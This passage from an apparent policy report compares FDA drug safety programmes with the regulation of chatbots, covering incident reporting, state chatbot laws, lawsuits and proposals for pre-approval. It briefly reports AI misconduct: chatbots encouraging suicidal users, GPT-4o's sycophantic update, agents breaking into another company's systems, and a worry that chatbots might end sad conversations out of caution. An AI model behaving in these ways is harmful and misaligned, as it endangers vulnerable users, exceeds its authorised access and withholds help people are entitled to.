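Their main example is the number of conversations in which Americans talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and it encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Taken literally, the number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the 2025 entries described very large groups of people. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Neither source can show whether chatbots became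 more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other figures. They put the number of relevant conversations at about 4 million in 2024, of which 2.4 million had a bad response, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did. The share with a bad response fell from 60 to about 33 per cent, while the number rose by two-thirds. They classify the trend as "mitigating", but when they allowed for uncertainty, only 59 per cent of their simulations gave that result.

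Even that may be too confident. They applied OpenAI's weekly estimate of suicidal planning to every chatbot in both years, so their exposure figure follows the number of users. The estimated improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on particularly difficult conversations. If other companies' chatbots did not improve as ChatGPT did, the true share of bad responses fell by less. Separating harm from exposure still keeps people from mistaking a growing market for a more dangerous product, but it can't make up for data that only the companies hold.

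The law does little to fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. California's law on frontier AI covers only a few developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, the researchers found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI.

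California's threshold is high. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which state officials said did not qualify. One user's suicide would be even less likely to qualify. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the federal government is also preparing a reporting process. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. The process focuses on breaches and hacks, so it may do little for people harmed by their own conversations with AI.

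States may act sooner. Their legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). From July 2027, an earlier California law on companion chatbots will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. In FDA's logic model, this count is an output. A rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing them.

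### When to tighten, loosen or end a programme

Reports and trials matter only if they change decisions. A regulator or company should write down before launch which results would lead it to tighten, loosen or end the programme, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to interpret the figures in their own favour.

FDA can end a safety programme (REMS), as it did for CAR-T cell therapies. In these treatments, a laboratory alters a patient's immune cells to attack a blood cancer, and doctors return them to the patient. The cells can cause a severe immune reaction or damage the nervous system. From the first approval in 2017, FDA required hospitals to be certified, train their staff and stock a drug that treats the immune reaction. In November 2024 it approved a new CAR-T therapy without a REMS, and in June 2025 it ended the programmes for the six older ones.

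FDA ended the programme although the therapies still carried risks, because it judged that cancer specialists now had long experience of recognising and treating the reactions, and that labels could convey the remaining safety information. It kept the boxed warnings and the 15-year follow-up studies that look for later cancers. It also cut the recommended stay near the hospital from four weeks to two, which matters to patients who live far from a treatment centre. The case for ending the programme was good, because hospitals had strong reasons of their own to stay prepared. But, as with alosetron, FDA lifted the rules everywhere at once, which makes it hard to tell whether they had made a difference.

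Tightening restrictions should require less evidence than loosening them when the harm is grave and the measure is easy to reverse. If several serious reports point to one model version and there is a plausible cause, a company should restore the earlier version first and investigate afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A raw count of reports is a poor reason for a permanent restriction, since publicity alone can raise the count. The HHS Office of Inspector General proposed that if FDA has changed a drug's programme several times and the programme still misses its goals, FDA should consider removing the drug from the market.

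A company should drop a requirement when it burdens many people and catches almost nothing, as the 19-day wait for isotretinoin did. It is harder to prove that removing a more useful safeguard is safe. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 users per million, and the company wants to show that removing one safeguard would add no more than 20 per million. With the same standards as before, it would need about 3.9 million users in each group, more than eight times as many as it needed to show that a safeguard halves the harm. It should therefore remove the safeguard in stages, starting with low-risk users, and restore it if warning signs increase.

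If a company ends a chatbot safeguard because its current model no longer needs it, it should also repeat the tests before each major change of model and bring the safeguard back if the new model fails. CAR-T therapies did not need this condition because hospital staff who have learned to treat an immune reaction will probably still know how to do it next year, whereas a chatbot that responds well to suicidal users may lose that ability in the next update.

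## Legal authority, responsibility and cost

Most chatbot safeguards are voluntary, and the company that built them can remove them at any time. A drug manufacturer can't drop a REMS on its own, because it needs the FDA's permission to sell the drug. State legislatures and courts have begun to impose duties on chatbot companies, but no American agency has similar power over a general-purpose chatbot.

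### What makes a drug programme enforceable

A manufacturer must show FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and FDA can withhold approval until the manufacturer accepts a safety programme. Inspectors can later visit its sites and examine its records.

FDA can also withdraw approval, but a manufacturer that objects can delay this for years. In October 2020 FDA proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had not confirmed its benefit, but it did not complete the withdrawal until April 2023. A regulator has most influence before a product is launched, because the company cannot sell it until it is approved but can keep selling it while contesting a withdrawal.

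The fines specific to REMS violations are small. Before adjustment for inflation, the initial maximum is $250,000 per violation, and the total for one proceeding cannot exceed $10 million, even if the company continues the violation after a warning. Sales of lenalidomide brought in that much about every seven hours in 2021. Other laws pose a greater threat to manufacturers. A drug sold in breach of its REMS counts as misbranded, so the government can seize it, ask a court to stop its sale or prosecute. In 2017 Novo Nordisk paid about $58 million to settle allegations about its diabetes drug Victoza. The drug's REMS required the company to warn doctors of a cancer risk, and its sales staff had allegedly played down the warning.

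The FDA has little direct control over the doctors and pharmacists who carry out these programmes. It relies on the manufacturer to exclude those who break the rules, even though they are the manufacturer's customers. The fentanyl manufacturers reported excluding nobody for inappropriate prescribing.

### Who does the work

The manufacturer pays for the database, the call centre and the reports to FDA. Doctors and pharmacists enter the data and sort out refused authorisations, usually without extra pay, and patients give up time for appointments and tests. If each of the million or so isotretinoin prescriptions for female patients in 2022 took ten minutes of doctors' and pharmacists' time, the total would be about 170,000 hours, the work of about 85 full-time staff. The manufacturer does not pay for those hours, so it has little financial reason to remove ineffective steps.

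A chatbot company can do more of the work itself because it runs the software, but it can still pass costs to others. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week. If 5 per cent of them followed a referral to a crisis line, the lines would receive about 60,000 extra contacts a week. A law that requires referrals should therefore also specify who pays for answering them.

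### How brand-name companies used safety rules against rivals

To get approval for a generic drug, a company must show that its version delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the body as the original. It usually needs between 1,500 and 5,000 units of the original for the tests and would normally buy them from a wholesaler. When distribution is restricted, it can't do this and has to ask the brand-name company for them, which loses money if the generic succeeds.

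Some brand-name companies refused to sell samples to generic manufacturers, citing safety. Mylan, a generic manufacturer, sued Celgene in 2014 over samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide. It alleged that Celgene kept refusing even after FDA accepted Mylan's precautions for handling thalidomide. Celgene denied wrongdoing, and the companies settled in 2019. The 2007 law that created REMS already barred companies from using the strictest REMS requirements to block or delay generics, but it gave generic manufacturers no quick way to obtain samples.

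The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, gave generic companies a legal way to obtain a brand-name drug when its maker won't supply it. If the drug's distribution is restricted, the generic company first asks FDA to confirm that its safety precautions are adequate. The brand-name company then has 31 days to supply enough of the drug on ordinary commercial terms. If it doesn't, the generic company can sue. A court can order delivery, award legal costs and impose a payment of up to the brand-name company's revenue from the drug during the delay, which removes the profit from stalling. The Act also made it easier for generic companies to run their own safety programme when talks about sharing the brand's programme drag on.

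Under the Act, FDA decides whether a rival can handle the drug safely, rather than the company with an interest in refusing access. The same conflict of interest could arise in AI. Many small chatbot companies rent a model from a larger company, which could cite safety as a reason to cut off a competitor or an outside researcher who finds embarrassing faults. A law that lets AI companies restrict access for safety should also let an independent body review their refusals.

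### Would costly duties favour large AI companies?

Expensive safety duties can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose a law requires audits and trials that cost every chatbot company a hypothetical $5 million a year. A service with 800 million users would pay less than one cent per user, while a start-up with 50,000 users would pay $100. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, accepts that high compliance costs may benefit existing large companies. It suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, along with help to comply.

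Exempting small companies from every duty would be a mistake, because people who lose access to a large chatbot may move to a small one with weaker safeguards. It would be better to exempt small companies only from the expensive duties. Any company can afford to show a crisis number and to stop its chatbot from claiming to be human. Lawmakers could require large trials only from companies with many users, and small companies could share detection software, much as drug manufacturers share a single REMS.

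*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking state rules that would exempt some of their key products. Exempting a popular chatbot could do more damage than exempting a start-up's, because far more people would be using it.

### Why most chatbots fall outside FDA's authority

FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software can be a device. The main test is intended use, meaning whether the company intends the product to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. FDA judges this mostly from the company's claims, though it can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. OpenAI knows that many people confide in ChatGPT but does not sell it as a treatment for depression. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is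 unrelated to disease.

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* defends this boundary even for chatbots built for mental health. It notes that Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps sold as treatments for diagnosed conditions, are regulated as devices, while the companies behind Ash and Wysa offer general support and say they do not diagnose or treat conditions. It also objects to the cost of device regulation, which starts with a registration fee of $11,423 a year and grows with the required testing and reports.

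The same article cites the Therabot trial as evidence that such chatbots help people. This weakens its case because a product that halves the symptoms of depression is hard to distinguish from a treatment. The intended-use test also creates a perverse incentive. A company that runs a trial and advertises the result risks regulation, while one that makes no medical claim can serve the same distressed people without having to prove anything. The therapy chatbot Woebot closed its app in 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of obtaining FDA authorisation.

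The FDA's advisers have discussed a prescription chatbot for depression, but approving one would not bring ChatGPT under the same rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has broader authority. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. It can act against a company that misleads users about safety, but it does not approve products before launch.

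### Chatbot laws now in force

State laws have filled part of the gap, and the most important ones apply even when a company makes no medical claim. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, both cover systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship. Whatever its company calls it, a general-purpose chatbot could be covered if it remembers its users and talks with them about their lives.

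| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | A published plan for responding to suicidal users; for known minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's AI companion law | Chatbots that remember users, ask about their emotions and sustain personal conversation | Referral to crisis services; a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
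| Australia's online safety code | Online services, including companion chatbots | Age checks and other measures to keep minors from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm | The eSafety Commissioner can seek up to A$49.5 million |
| Illinois HB 1806 | AI in therapy | No AI therapy or treatment decisions without a licensed professional | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, with duties that depend on use | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI; no manipulation that causes significant harm | Fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned manipulation |

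Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns companies about class actions under the new state laws. With California's minimum payment of $1,000 per violation, a company would owe at least $100 million if a court found one violation for each of 100,000 users, ten times the maximum REMS fines FDA can seek in one proceeding.

Fraser and colleagues compared the Australian code, the two American laws and OpenAI's own policies. They found the Australian code strong on access and accountability but weaker on unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. OpenAI's policies did the most to address those relationships but offered little accountability. The company's promise to discourage emotional dependence would be more useful if a regulator could check whether the company keeps it.

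Many protections for children apply only if the company knows that the user is a child, which gives it a reason not to find out. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill that requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" and an Arizona bill that covers only minors who hold an account, so it would not protect a 13-year-old who uses a chatbot without signing in. But under a broader standard, companies that fear liability may demand identity documents from everyone.

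Other states have copied parts of these laws. The number of states with a chatbot law depends on the definition. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) lists 11 as of June, while MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that 12 acted in the first half of 2026 alone. Governors vetoed bills in California in 2025 and Arizona in 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. The California bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could show that they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Drug law similarly requires the company to prove safety first.

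Laws on AI therapy focus on what companies claim about their products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) distinguishes Utah's chatbot-specific law from those in Illinois and Nevada, which govern AI in licensed mental-health care. Nevada bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide such care. These laws stop companies from selling AI as a therapist, but they do much less when someone uses a general-purpose chatbot as one.

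Fraser and colleagues describe companion chatbots as "low-risk" products under the EU's AI Act, with only basic transparency duties. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in force since February 2025, could also apply, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm followed or was likely. The EU's new product liability rules may matter more. From 9 December 2026, member states must treat software as a product, and people can claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A psychiatrist's diagnosis could establish the harm, but the claimant would still have to address what caused it.

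### Congress

Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act in June, 267 to 117. The bill would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children and to offer parental controls for chatbots. States could still pass stricter laws. Several senators prefer the Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a duty of care on platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

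Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a Senate committee's later approval of four proposals, some of which deal with chatbots. Several other bills are more specific:

- The CHATBOT Act, introduced in April 2026, would require family accounts. Ambrose explains that parents could use them to set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off notifications.
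- The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18.
- A bill that News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before the session ends in January will lapse. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that senators hope to use the annual defence bill to pass a measure on online child sexual exploitation. That measure would do little about delusion or dependence.

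The states' authority is also in dispute. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that in June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal rules on online safety and age verification. One national rule would spare small companies the cost of following dozens of different ones. But if Congress blocked state laws and passed a weak replacement, users in California and New York would lose protections they already have.

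### Lawsuits and free speech

Without a federal regulator, families have turned to the courts. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists their main arguments: that the chatbot's design is defective, or that the company failed to warn of known dangers, was negligent, or deceived the public about safety. A design claim can succeed only if the chatbot is legally a product, and the US Constitution's First Amendment may protect its output.

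The most important ruling on user harm came in a lawsuit by Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, against Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the companies had compared the output with other protected expression without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech.

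The distinction between design and ideas is useful but hard to apply. A missing age check is a matter of design. A chatbot's declarations of love also result from its design, but they consist of words. If higher courts decide that these words are protected speech, a state might still be able to require age checks or crisis referrals but find it much harder to forbid chatbots from flattering people. FDA seldom faces this problem because the drugs it regulates don't communicate with users.

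Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Settlements can compensate families sooner, but they leave the legal questions open and may keep internal evidence private.

New cases may settle some of these questions. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a father's claim that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to take his own life, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a user with bipolar disorder. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a mass shooting case in which a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's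 Crimes* reports OpenAI's position that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That defence would be weaker in a case like Adam Raine's, where OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged hundreds of his messages.

Some users may never get their case heard in court because they accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration. A bill introduced in November 2026 would stop companies from enforcing such terms when a minor is harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor whom Mollenkamp quotes, told senators that a right to sue means little if it ends in secret arbitration.

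### Should a regulator approve chatbots like drugs?

In 2023, after interviewing 20 experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made one of the fullest cases for requiring approval before release. It based its proposal on the rules for the most dangerous class of medical devices, such as implanted heart valves. It argued that foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots, are at least as complex as these devices and may carry risks as severe. Developers would have to satisfy a regulator before release, outside auditors would test the model, and the regulator could later order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The strongest reason for this is that the developer knows most about the model and profits from it, so it should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so users discovered the problem after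 release.

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) applies similar reasoning to companion chatbots. It argues that society keeps harmful medical products off the market but lets technology companies release products first and study the harm later. Treating companion chatbots as a public health threat would justify banning them for minors and removing addictive features. The commentary is persuasive about who should bear the risk while the harms are uncertain. But it states as fact that chatbots have convinced people to kill themselves and induced psychosis, whereas the evidence so far seldom separates a chatbot's effects from problems the user already had.

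If Congress applied the rules for medical devices to chatbots unchanged, an approved chatbot might also be safer from lawsuits than an unapproved one, which supporters of approval might not want. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks many state lawsuits over its design and warnings. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient's suit over the warnings on an approved drug.

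A duty of care would require the company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, without a regulator listing every step in advance. Fraser and colleagues favour an open-ended duty because narrow rules miss harms that nobody has yet defined, and because companies have great power over users who are attached to their products. *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the Consumer Federation of America endorsed by more than 70 organisations, is also based on the company's responsibility and compares chatbots with chargers that catch fire. Free-speech groups object that such a broad duty would let officials reshape lawful conversation. A company unsure what the duty requires might also end any conversation that turns sad.

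Ambrose opposes extending bans, time limits and universal age checks from social media to AI, and prefers parental controls, more research and clear standards for AI that provides licensed professional services. This is the strongest case against medical regulation, because it would regulate a chatbot that acts as a therapist but not one that helps with spreadsheets. Its weakness is that the same chatbot may do both.

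### Three differences from a drug

The strongest argument against drug-style approval is that chatbots have no single intended use. FDA can compare a drug's benefits and risks in people with one disease, but no trial could do this for everything people do with ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that medical devices are not general-purpose and proposes that existing agencies also review particular uses according to their risk. A regulator could, for example, require approval for romantic role play or therapy but not for translation. A duty of care suits mixed use better because it covers whatever the company can foresee, and OpenAI's own figures make suicidal users foreseeable. Opponents of medical regulation are right that a spreadsheet assistant isn't a medicine, but the company should still be responsible for a bad reply to a user in crisis.

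Because AI models change often, requiring full approval of every version would leave users with old models and their faults. According to Brookings, a medical device usually takes about seven years to reach the market and a drug about nine. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 15 months. Even a one-year wait for approval would have delayed OpenAI's October 2025 improvements to replies in sensitive conversations.

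The FDA already has ways to reduce such delays. The maker of an AI medical device can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. A drug company can strengthen a warning before getting approval. A chatbot regulator could combine the two by requiring set tests before a major update and letting companies make urgent safety fixes immediately. Under a duty of care, the company stays responsible for every version, but the courts may take years to judge one. Setzer died in February 2024, and the settlement came almost two years later, after Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors.

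A company can also correct a hosted chatbot for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. This weakens the case for long trials before release and strengthens the case for a regulator that can demand data and order a rapid return to an earlier version. But an update can harm many people before it is reversed. If an update gravely harmed one user in a million each week, a service with 800 million weekly users would harm 800 people in the first week. Slow harm, such as dependence, might go unnoticed for months.

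Nor can a developer recall a model after publishing its weights, so any check on the model itself has to come before publication.
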